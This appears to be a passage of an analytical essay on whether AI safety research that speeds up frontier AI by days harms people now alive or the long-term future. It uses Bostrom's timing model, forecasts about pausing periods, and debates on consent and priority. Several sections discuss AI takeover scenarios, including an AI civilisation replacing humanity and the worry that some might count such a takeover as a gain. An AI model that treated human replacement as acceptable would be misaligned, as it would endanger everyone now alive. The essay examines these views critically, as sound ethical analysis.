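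Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In Bostrom's scenario, 14 days would reduce a 10% risk only to about 9.5%. The company may learn something from practising, but a pause this short would do little to make spillover safe.

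Forecasters have estimated how much the waiting period would delay advanced AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model.

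A delay of 126 days is eighteen weeks, so it can be compared with a one-week speed-up. With a risk of 10%, safety progress of 10% a year and the actual death rate, the delay would benefit people now alive as much as a cut in risk of about 0.16 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, it would harm them as much as a rise in risk of about 0.39 points. Supporters of the delay who accept the second figure would have to argue that the extra time is unusually productive, whereas ordinary progress would be enough under the first.

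Lifland thinks the wait is too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, probably an international agreement too. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and he talks much less about agreements with other countries. In terms of the model, they disagree about how high the risk will be at launch and how quickly safety work can reduce it. If Lifland is right that the risk will stay high for years, the risk at launch would be above the break-even figure, so a speed-up is probably bad for the living at either death rate.

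The same dispute produced evidence about how much a change in one company's training schedule affects when advanced AI arrives. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If speed-ups shrink in the same way, an interpretability finding that saves a company a week of training might bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. The effect on people now alive would then have the same sign as the figures for one week, but be less than a seventh as large.

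## Comparing the longtermist sum

The value of a small speed-up to people now alive depends largely on how many of them die each year. A longtermist can almost ignore that figure, for reasons Bostrom explained in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which begins as an argument for going faster.

### From speed to safety

The argument runs as follows:

1. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with lives worth living.
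2. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the figure would be about 10^29.
3. Anyone who wants the greatest total happiness therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology, even by a second.
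4. But humanity may never settle the stars at all, because an existential catastrophe may come first. Bostrom means by this an event that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve.
5. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays we can influence last years or decades. A delay costs a sliver of the future, while a catastrophe costs nearly all of it.

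Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. The argument also assumes that future lives would be good on the whole, that their value adds up, and that a life counts about the same whenever someone lives it.

In the earlier example, the risk at launch is 10% and falls by 10% a year, so launching a week early adds about 0.020 percentage points of risk. At Bostrom's rate, that added risk outweighs the benefit of arriving about 200,000 years earlier. The speed-up brings arrival forward by only seven days, so the harm is about ten million times the benefit.

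A longtermist also cares about the 1.2 million people who die in a week. But on the more conservative of Bostrom's two estimates, a delay of a millionth of a second loses more potential lives than that.

The answer would be the same even if a billion years is a large overestimate. If an outside event fixed the date when humanity ends, gaining the week would be worth the added risk only if the good future after launch would last less than about 85 years.

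### Where the two sums part

Bostrom also planned to study launch timing from an impersonal perspective, but he set that work aside and warned that he might never finish it. His two papers are enough to build a simple version of the analysis. Everything here is measured in catastrophe risk, so a speed-up "worth 0.01" is as good as cutting the risk by one percentage point.

For people now alive, a speed-up is worth, per year,

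h(1 − P) − m1 − rP

This is the slope of the timing model with its sign reversed, because the launch moves earlier, and divided by the 1,400 years that a successful launch gives each person. For a longtermist who expects a good future to last T years, a speed-up is worth

(1 − P)/T − rP

The first term is there because an earlier launch, if it succeeds, adds a year to a future of T years.

Both sums contain the same charge, rP, for the safety work that nobody gets to do. They differ in what they set against it. The living get a credit of h(1 − P) − m1, which is the deaths averted, less the small risk of dying that remains after launch. The longtermist's credit is at most one part in T. With T at a billion years, one week comes out like this:

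| Percentage points of risk | Credit | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living, if 2.5% die each year | 0.042 | 0.020 | +0.022 |
| Living, if 0.75% die each year | 0.012 | 0.020 | −0.009 |
| Longtermist | 0.000000002 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

At the actual death rate, both views count the one-week speed-up as a cost, so a researcher could call the spillover a cost without choosing between them. The views agree whenever the risk is above the break-even level for people alive today, which here is 6%. If the risk is below 6% but above the longtermist's break-even level of about one in a hundred million, people alive today gain from the speed-up but the longtermist still objects to it.

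That gap greatly affects how long to wait. With these figures, people now alive would do best if the launch were delayed about five years. The longtermist would want to wait about 150 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. The formula leaves out every danger except AI, and including the others makes the wait much shorter.

Both sides count the same loss only if they use the same value for P, and they may have good reason not to. If there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI, and that would kill half of humanity, someone counting present deaths can set P at 10%. A longtermist may use something close to the full 20%, because they may think that survivors living under AI control forever would have lost most of what humanity could have achieved. The longtermist's value can also be the lower one, because a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the rest free to rebuild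 would be dreadful for the living but might do fairly little damage to the long-term future.

### What it is worth to arrive sooner

The longtermist's credit, small as it is, may still be too large. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is how well things are going at each moment, so that the area underneath is the total value. Bringing all progress forward by a year slides the curve to the left. (Ord calls this an advancement, and keeps the word "speed-up" for a lasting change in the pace of progress.)

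The value of advancing progress by a year depends on what brings humanity to an end. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level, which may be much higher. Ord writes the gain as (vτ − v0) × δt, where v0 is the value of a year now, vτ is the value of a year at the end, and δt is the number of years by which progress is advanced. If humanity's own inventions bring about the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and the change is −v0 × δt, the loss of one year like the present one. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

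The gain does not grow with the length of the future in either case, but the value of avoiding extinction does. Ord finds that if the future lasts a million years, which is typical for a species, arriving a year early is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term. Arriving a week early is worth about a fiftieth of that. So even a longtermist who expects the future to last a million years rather than a billion would consider the lost week of safety work more than ten thousand times as important as arriving a week early.

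The credit would be larger if life kept getting better exponentially. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, launching one year earlier would make every later year 2% better, and at our figures that would outweigh the lost safety work. Ord doubts that such growth could last, since physical limits suggest much slower growth over long periods. Discounting the future at 2% a year would also reverse the result. But Ord describes a case for progress that depends on impatience as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", and a person who discounts at that rate is no longer a longtermist.

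He thinks advances in particular areas, such as defensive technology or collective wisdom, could do a lot of long-term good by lowering risk, and he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. A longtermist should therefore value a safety project for its safety gain, because the speed-up has almost no value.

### If AI outlives us

So far the longtermist has assumed that a catastrophe at launch destroys the future. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that an asteroid would do this but AI may not. Systems capable of killing everyone would presumably survive, and they might build a civilisation of their own and spread through the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the astronomical number of later lives might still come about, with AIs living them. In that case,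 both sides of the comparison would again consist of present deaths.

Barnett says he would accept a year's delay to cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a decade's delay to cut it by one. Our example falls between these, with a year's delay cutting the chance by about one point. A year's deaths are equivalent to about three quarters of a point, so the delay is narrowly worthwhile by Barnett's own method. But he would reject the inputs, because he thinks the chance of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

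The commenter Denkenberger replied to Barnett that the long-term stakes vanish only if a future run by AIs would be as valuable as one run by humans, to within one part in a billion or less. Otherwise even a small difference, multiplied over the whole future, outweighs everything that happens to people alive today. If a longtermist thinks an AI future would be worth 10% less in expectation, perhaps because the AIs might feel nothing, the added risk from our week outweighs 20,000 years of earlier arrival instead of 200,000 years.

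Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control, prevention adds only a period of human rule that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control was likely, but said that Barnett's answer required it to be certain. If there is a 1% chance that humans would keep control for good, our figure of 20,000 years falls to 200, which is still far more than a week.

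Denkenberger seems to be right about the size of the stakes, but their direction is harder to establish. His reply to Barnett depends on human control being better than AI control in expectation, and he acknowledges that some people think it would be worse. A longtermist who agreed with them would have to count an AI takeover as a gain. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns about this possibility, and in particular that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. In this case, a person-affecting view can be more cautious than longtermism, reversing their usual positions, because it counts eight billion deaths as a full loss whatever the AIs go on to enjoy.

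Some catastrophes would also leave no successors. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, gave the example of someone using AI to make a biological weapon before AI can run without people. The AIs would then stop too, because no one would be left to run the power plants. Tremlett thought such an extinction unlikely. But even if only 1% of the catastrophe risk were of this kind, and that part fell at the same rate as the rest, the lost week would still outweigh about 2,000 years of earlier arrival.

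Barnett also doubts, more generally, that anyone can foresee the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree even about what a housing law will do in twenty years. This is a good reason to distrust most claims about the far future. Extinction is the obvious exception, because it can't be undone, and we don't need to know what our descendants would have done to know that there won't be any. A takeover that leaves a thriving AI civilisation is a much less clear exception, so Barnett's doubt still largely applies to it.

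His doubt about delay could matter even more. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If AI is the same, waiting achieves little and r is close to zero, so the charge nearly disappears from both sums. But people could learn from a plane crash because most of them survived it. With AI, they can learn this way only from the models that come before the dangerous one. Learning from use also takes time, as the commenter titotal objected, and faster progress leaves less time between models.

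### Getting through the danger sooner

Engineered plagues or nuclear war might also end humanity while we wait to launch AI. If a successful launch would protect us from these dangers, each year of waiting adds to the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this accumulating risk against the one-off risk of deploying AI.

We can add this to the longtermist's sum. Let b be the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, and assume that a successful launch removes it. The credit becomes b(1 − P), plus the negligible term in T, and a small speed-up helps when

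P < b/(b + r)

This has almost the same form as the break-even test for living people, but it uses the annual chance of human extinction instead of a person's annual chance of dying.

If the risk from AI is 10% and falls by 10% a year, a longtermist would favor the speed-up only if b, the chance of some other existential catastrophe, were at least about 1.2% a year, or roughly 11% a decade. If b were 0.1% a year, the speed-up would help only when the risk from AI was below about 1%. Even so, a b of 0.1% cuts the longtermist's ideal wait from about 150 years to 22. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

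He also noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept higher risks than this, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer might plan to launch once the risk is below 19%, the break-even level at Bostrom's death rate. A published technique that lowers the risk from 25% to 15% would lead that developer to launch now. Without the technique, the developer would have had to wait, and a longtermist might have preferred a long wait to a 15% risk, other dangers aside.

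*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a broader case for speed. It argues that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough that people will give up more for safety. Risk might then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The 2025 revision finds that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

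Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument works best for dangers that build up year by year, such as the chance that somebody fires a nuclear missile. Launching an advanced AI system is different, because the risk comes from the launch itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk from them unchanged. They add that faster growth increases the total if risk rises more than proportionally with the number of experiments under way at once. In the timing model, an earlier launch is also riskier because safety work has had less time.

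The case for speed is also about faster progress in every field at once. Spillover from an interpretability paper makes AI better a week sooner without making governments richer or voters more willing to pay for safety, so it brings little of the benefit that comes from wealth.

Critics doubt the wealth effect. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's original model, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum digest of his work. If consumption doesn't drive the risk, the model gives no strong reason to expect risk to fall as people get richer. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thinks the argument probably fails if the peak of the curve is high enough, as it may be for advanced AI. The commenter would rather spend a larger share of resources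 on safety than change the growth rate. Safety researchers are in effect already doing this, which is a reason to fund their projects but not to welcome any faster AI progress that results.

### Avoiding a bigger jump later

Another reason for speed is that holding AI back now may lead to a sudden jump later, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while nobody trained new models, and developers would apply all of those improvements at once when the pause ended. That jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and people would have had no practice at living with weaker systems.

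This is a serious objection to a badly designed pause, but less of a reason to welcome spillover, since a researcher who avoids a speed-up doesn't stop anyone from training models. Spillover from interpretability can even make a jump in capability larger. A better model design lets developers get more out of the chips they already own, which adds to unused capability unless they start using it gradually. The objection favours spillover mainly where a finding leads companies to release modest improvements earlier, and the public and regulators use the extra time to adapt.

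Spillover is best for both longtermists and people alive today when a developer keeps its launch date and adds the saved week to its pause. This lowers the risk by about 0.21 percentage points, which at Bostrom's 2003 rate is worth about two million years of delay. If the length of the pause is fixed, the longtermist loses from spillover. So before welcoming a finding that helps a developer, a longtermist would want to know whether the developer has committed to a launch date or only to the length of its pause.

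## Testing the result: age, consent and how soon medicine would improve

So far we have given everyone alive the same death rate. But people differ a great deal in how soon they are likely to die, so a speed-up that is bad for the living as a whole can be very good for some of them.

### Young and old

The break-even test also works for a single person if we use that person's own death rate. The ages in the table are approximate and assume average health in a rich country.

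| Person | Chance of dying in a year | Break-even risk if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | If it cuts the risk by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 0.07% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Aged 40 | 0.2% | 1% | 11% |
| Aged 60 | 1% | 8% | 46% |
| Aged 70 | 2% | 15% | 64% |
| Aged 80 | 5% | 32% | 82% |

The figure for the 20-year-old is near zero because Bostrom's model gives everyone a healthy 20-year-old's death rate after a successful launch. A 20-year-old who already has that death rate gains nothing from an earlier launch, which is also slightly riskier. They still want a launch before they grow old. If the risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for them is in about twenty years, when they are forty and the risk is close to 1%.

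Rosa, who is seventy with a weak heart, may well have the death rate of an average eighty-year-old, in which case she would gain from a speed-up at any risk below about 32%. Someone with a 50% chance of dying this year would gain at any risk below 87%.

With a 10% risk, launching a week earlier raises a 20-year-old's chance of being killed by about one in 5,000, but lowers an 80-year-old's overall chance of dying too soon by about one in 1,500. In rich countries, the gain starts to exceed the loss when people are in their sixties, and in poor countries somewhat earlier. Probably no more than one or two people in ten are past that point today.

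A heart patient faces the risks of both the disease and the operation, so it makes sense to weigh one against the other. A small speed-up in AI progress mostly benefits people who are old or ill, while most of the added risk falls on people who are neither, which makes the comparison with heart surgery somewhat weaker.

### Priority to the worse off

One response is to give more weight to the old and the ill. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are sick, poor or near death have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many of them would also die before the odds improved.

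He argues that the younger populations of poor countries don't imply that the poor would prefer a later launch, because their youth doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much narrower, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

We can estimate how much priority the oldest people would need for the answer to change. Suppose the oldest tenth of the world's people account for 60% of deaths. If each of these people counts double, the effective death rate rises from 0.75% to about 1.1%, and the break-even risk rises from 6% to about 9%. For a speed-up to be worthwhile at a 10% risk, each would have to count about two and a half times as much as anyone else, which is a strong but not absurd preference.

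It is less obvious that the old are the ones who are badly off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had 80. Bostrom doubts that years already lived should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the better claim just for having lived less. It seems more plausible to compare whole lifespans, and on that basis the two are equal.

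He thinks people of about eighty in rich countries are worst off when judged by whole lifespans. The young can expect decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. In poor countries the pattern is less clear because many children die very young.

The "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. On this view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much beyond seventy makes a person little better off, because a life can hold only so much good. The old then have almost nothing to gain from a speed-up, while the young could lose years that count. As a rough estimate, if half of all deaths come before seventy and each of those deaths takes away twenty-odd years, while a catastrophe would take nearly forty years from the average person, the break-even risk falls to between 1% and 2%.

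Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer waits, but he thinks it confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. People tire of life at ninety because they are in pain, dependent on others and have lost their friends. If medicine restored their health and their friends were still alive, another decade could be as good as any before it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who spoke for these patients underestimated how much they wanted to live.

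The study is good evidence that years past eighty are worth having, even in poor health. It doesn't show whether the five-hundredth year of a life is worth as much as the fiftieth, because nobody has lived that long. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that most societies give very little priority to extending life and often treat the wish for it as a neurosis of the rich. That may be because nobody can yet offer people an extra century of healthy life.

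### Caution and impatience

Someone can reject the full cup view and still think that each additional year adds a little less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining years if tails meant dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a standard formula from health economics. With the parameter value he chooses, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good. He also tries discounting, in which people value each future year of their lives 3% less than the year before it. The table shows the best wait when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, using his death rate of 2.5%.

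| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone makes people more patient about the launch, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, and discounting shrinks that benefit more than it shrinks the value of the ordinary years before launch. In the test for small speed-ups, the discount rate is added to the denominator, which lowers the break-even risk from 6% to just under 5% at the actual death rate.

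The third row has a larger effect on our question. If life after launch is twice as good and people discount at 3%, the break-even risk at the actual death rate rises to about 15.5%. A one-week speed-up at a 10% risk, which harmed the living in the earlier calculation, now helps them. Life would need to become only about a third better for this to happen, because everyone who survives gets the better life a week sooner, including people in no danger of dying. With discounting, that week counts almost in full, while the later centuries count for little. Without discounting, the gain is tiny compared with a life of 1,400 years, and doubling the quality of life raises the break-even risk only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

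So the conclusion that a speed-up harms the living at a 10% risk depends on them not being very impatient. A 3% discount rate is quite steep for one's own life. Someone who applied it consistently would care only a twentieth as much about a year of their life a century from now as about this year. Many people treat money this way, but it isn't clear that an ethical view should discount years of life like this, especially when the decision could kill the people involved.

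Caution about long gambles lowers the break-even risk, from about 25% to 18% in Bostrom's figures. A similar proportional cut at the actual death rate would lower it from 15.5% to about 11%, which is too close to 10% to settle the matter.

### How soon people would stop dying

The basic model assumes that death rates fall on the day of launch, but even optimists expect new treatments to take years. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is built around the idea of a century's scientific progress in a decade. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of the advanced kind would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach enough people to affect death rates. Trials of treatments for ageing may be especially slow, because the most convincing evidence is that people who take them live longer.

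Covid vaccines show how these delays can differ. Regulators authorised the first ones unusually quickly, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A year after that, at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The science was done by then, but people there lacked doses and the money to buy and deliver them.

If treatments always arrive ten years after launch, the delay hardly changes the benefit of a speed-up. More than 600 million people would die during the wait, but launching a week sooner would also bring the treatments a week sooner, saving the people who would have died in the last week of the ten years.

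A fixed delay can even strengthen the case for speed, because the people now alive will be ten years older when treatments arrive and dying at a higher rate. If about 0.9% of them were dying each year by then, the break-even risk would rise from 6% to about 7%. For an individual, the delay is roughly equivalent to being ten years older. The eighty-year-old's break-even risk rises from 32% to almost 60%, because they would probably die before the treatments came and so would lose less from a failed launch.

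The case for speed weakens if speeding up AI by a week brings treatments forward by less than a week. This could happen if a factory opens on a date that has nothing to do with AI, or if a health ministry buys new drugs only once a year. A five-year trial need not have this effect, because it can start a week sooner if researchers find the drug a week sooner. If treatments come half a week sooner for each week's speed-up, the break-even risk falls from 6% to about 3%. If they come no sooner, living people gain no extra years and still bear the added risk.

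Nobody knows which of these is most accurate. Some treatments will probably be delayed by the science and others by a lack of money or buildings, so it seems reasonable to assume that a week's speed-up brings the average treatment forward by somewhat less than a week. This is a reason to think 6% is too high for a world that launches soon, unless people are as impatient as the discounting above requires.

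### Who gets the treatments, and whether AI is needed for them

One commenter asked Bostrom why everyone should expect a longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Faster AI progress would then benefit almost none of the people exposed to its risks.

In a less extreme case, half of humanity gets the treatments and the other half goes on living and dying as now. Measured in years of life, the break-even risk falls only from 6.0% to 5.8%. The problem with counting years is that people without access hardly affect the result, because a catastrophe takes only 40 years from each of them and 1,400 from each person with access. If we count lives instead, the break-even risk falls to about 3%, because half the deaths we hoped to prevent would happen anyway while a catastrophe would still kill everyone.

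The second answer seems better. A method that gives poor people less protection from a catastrophe because they can't afford the cure is hard to defend. If the worst off would get the treatments late or never, giving them extra weight is a reason for caution, which reverses the argument from priority.

Medicine might also improve without advanced AI. If ordinary research halved the death rate before launch, the break-even risk would fall from 6% to just under 3%. Bostrom tests a more drastic case, in which death rates drop to those of a healthy 20-year-old once developers have advanced AI but before they deploy it. If it takes five years to reach advanced AI and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause before deployment grows from 9.4 months to 1.3 years. At a starting risk of 50%, it grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

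A critic complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in great detail but never says how likely progress in longevity medicine is. The complaint is fair, since the answer could change his conclusions. In the discussion, Bostrom said that this progress had been slow so far. He thought less advanced AI might speed it up, which is another reason to pause late rather than early.

Other commenters mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. If cryonics works, people who die before launch may still benefit from the launch, so there is less reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, so for now cryonics makes almost no difference to how many people would be lost by waiting.

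### Consent

All these calculations cover what would be good for people but leave out whether they agree to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, though the driver, unlike the companies, asks the passengers first. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

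Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can simply be applied to AI. If everyone on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affects many people. Without a veto, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it, which is not informed consent in the medical sense. He argues for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he said this consent should come from at least a "solid majority of the world's population", and called it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper didn't mention consent.

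Bostrom answered a similar complaint, that he was leaving the decision to a utilitarian planner instead of the patient. He said a patient can make the final choice and still want someone to work out the odds. In his view, we can study how a choice would affect people without deciding who should make it. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

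A majority could also vote against a speed-up that benefits living people overall. If people voted only on how a one-week speed-up affected their own chance of living, most would gain from it only if the risk at launch were below about 1%, because the world's median age is in the early thirties. The total for everyone alive favours the speed-up at any risk below 6%, so the majority would reject a beneficial speed-up if the risk were between about 1% and 6%.

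Someone who favors adding up gains and losses can object that a vote gives a young person's small loss as much weight as an old person's large gain. Those who side with Häggström can answer that people should be able to refuse a risk to their lives even when others would gain more than they lose. But old and ill people didn't agree to wait either. Anyone who objects to the speed-up because people haven't consented to it therefore needs a further reason to treat waiting as the default, such as the view that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an existing one.

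Consent seems most relevant to the launch, because a researcher can't ask the public to vote on an interpretability paper. If voters or their governments will have a real say over the launch, a paper that brings the decision forward by a week does little to reduce their control over it. If a few companies will decide alone, the researcher is adding slightly to a risk that most people never accepted.

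Häggström gives another example of how small additions mount up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, since after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Likewise, fifty safety projects that each save a week bring the launch forward by almost a year if their savings don't overlap.

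### What the living want for those who come after

People tend to want more than a long life for themselves. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that it leaves out ordinary wishes, such as wanting one's children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world one understands. People now alive have these wishes, so someone with a person-affecting view can count them. Relatedly, Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand, they would think you were mad.

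Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people want time for their grandchildren and young people want cures for their grandparents. He said the wish for humanity to continue belonged to the analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside. He also said he meant the view in his paper as one part of a more complicated ethics, like one party in a parliament, and not as the correct view.

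The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in the same way, since nobody is wishing for the opposite on behalf of an elderly relative. One can add it to the break-even test. Suppose each person cares about humanity's survival a tenth as much as about their own life, including the years a successful launch would add. The break-even risk falls from 6% to 5.5%. If they care about both equally, it falls to about 3%. (The risk of catastrophe here has to mean extinction, since people would feel differently about a disaster that humanity survived.)

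Another commenter got a much larger effect by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People who waited that long could expect to live about 1,000 years, compared with 1,120 if they chose the date best for themselves.

The two results differ because the second assumes that people give up the whole tenth, however little safety the last years of waiting add. If they instead care about humanity's survival a tenth as much as about themselves, the best wait in the same case is only about 1.4 years. The commenter's figure is better read as showing that people alive now lose little by waiting somewhat past the best date, so even mild concern for future generations could reasonably lead them to accept a few more years.

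The strength of that concern is disputed. One critic of Bostrom thought almost any politician would be horrified by the idea of everyone becoming infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. The critic also pointed out that governments plan decades ahead on the climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the present population than on such plans, and often leave their successors large debts.

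Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that participants, when asked in the simplest way, "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". The survey compared extinction with a catastrophe that kills most people but lets humanity recover, so it does not show that people are indifferent to extinction. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. People seem to think first of the deaths, and to value the future more when reminded of it.

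Barnett replies to appeals to the future by arguing that if we give possible people significant weight, there are so many of them that everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. He finds that ghastly, and would reject it even if he thought AI was riskier. But his reply is aimed at longtermism, not at a living person's wish for humanity to continue. That wish can count only as much as the person cares about it, however many descendants there might be. Barnett also admits that his case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low. Most of the objections here lower the risk at which a speed-up stops being worthwhile, so they matter much less to someone who already puts the risk below 1%.

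### Killing 97% to save the rest

Another commenter found a troubling implication in a footnote. Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk stand for the expected share of people killed. His 97% result, which compares launching now with never launching, would therefore also favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. That averages 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 expected without a launch. Almost everyone would call such a launch monstrous. The commenter thought a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse, because most likely nobody would be left to rebuild.

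Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The comparison covers only life expectancy. It leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, though his later models include some of these considerations. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. And killing 97% produces very unequal lives, while the gamble gives everyone the same fate.

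These replies address the 97% figure, which doesn't apply to a small speed-up. But the commenter argued that the same objection holds at lower risks, and it does hold for a speed-up of a single week. If the risk at launch is 5%, just under the break-even figure, launching a week earlier causes about 830,000 expected deaths and prevents about 1.1 million. Many people who would welcome a treatment that saved 1.1 million lives would refuse to kill 830,000 others to provide it.

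Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is of limited help here. A lab that launches a dangerous system does more than allow progress, and if the launch goes wrong, it has killed people. The researcher whose paper saved the lab a week is less directly connected to both the deaths and the lives saved. Someone who discounts the deaths because they also depend on other people's choices should discount the cures for the same reason.

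## Judging a real project: size of the speed-up, safety gain and publication

If launching AI a week earlier is bad for people now alive, launching it a day earlier is also bad for them, by about a seventh as much. Shrinking a speed-up therefore makes it less harmful but doesn't make it beneficial. Its size matters when a researcher weighs it against the project's safety gain, which must be large to justify bringing AI forward by a few days.

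Let d be the speed-up in years and S the safety gain, measured as a cut in catastrophe risk. A project is good for people now alive if

S > d × [rP + m1 − h(1 − P)]

and good for a longtermist if

S > d × rP

which leaves out the longtermist's negligible credit for arriving sooner. Since rP is how much ordinary safety work lowers the risk in a year, the longtermist's test is simple: the project has to advance safety by more days than it advances AI. People now alive can be less strict. In the running example, the launch carries a 10% risk, safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, and 0.75% of people die each year. A project that brings AI forward by a week then has to do as much for safety as the whole field does in three days. If 2.5% of people die each year, it needn't do anything for safety at all.

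These amounts are small, so it is easier to count them in chances per million that everyone dies. One chance in a million is about 8,200 expected deaths. Each day of speed-up is as bad for people now alive as adding 12 chances per million, and as bad on a longtermist view as adding 29. At the higher death rate, a day of speed-up is instead as good for people now alive as removing 31 chances per million.

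### Estimating the speed-up

Suppose an interpretability paper shows engineers how to train equally good models with 5% less computing power. If effective compute (the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows tenfold a year, the paper puts its users about eight days ahead. That is the most time the improvement could save, and its effect on the launch date will usually be smaller.

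An improvement speeds up AI progress only if a leading developer adopts it and keeps it as its models grow. The public record on induction heads suggests that this happens much less often than one would expect from acknowledgements in papers.

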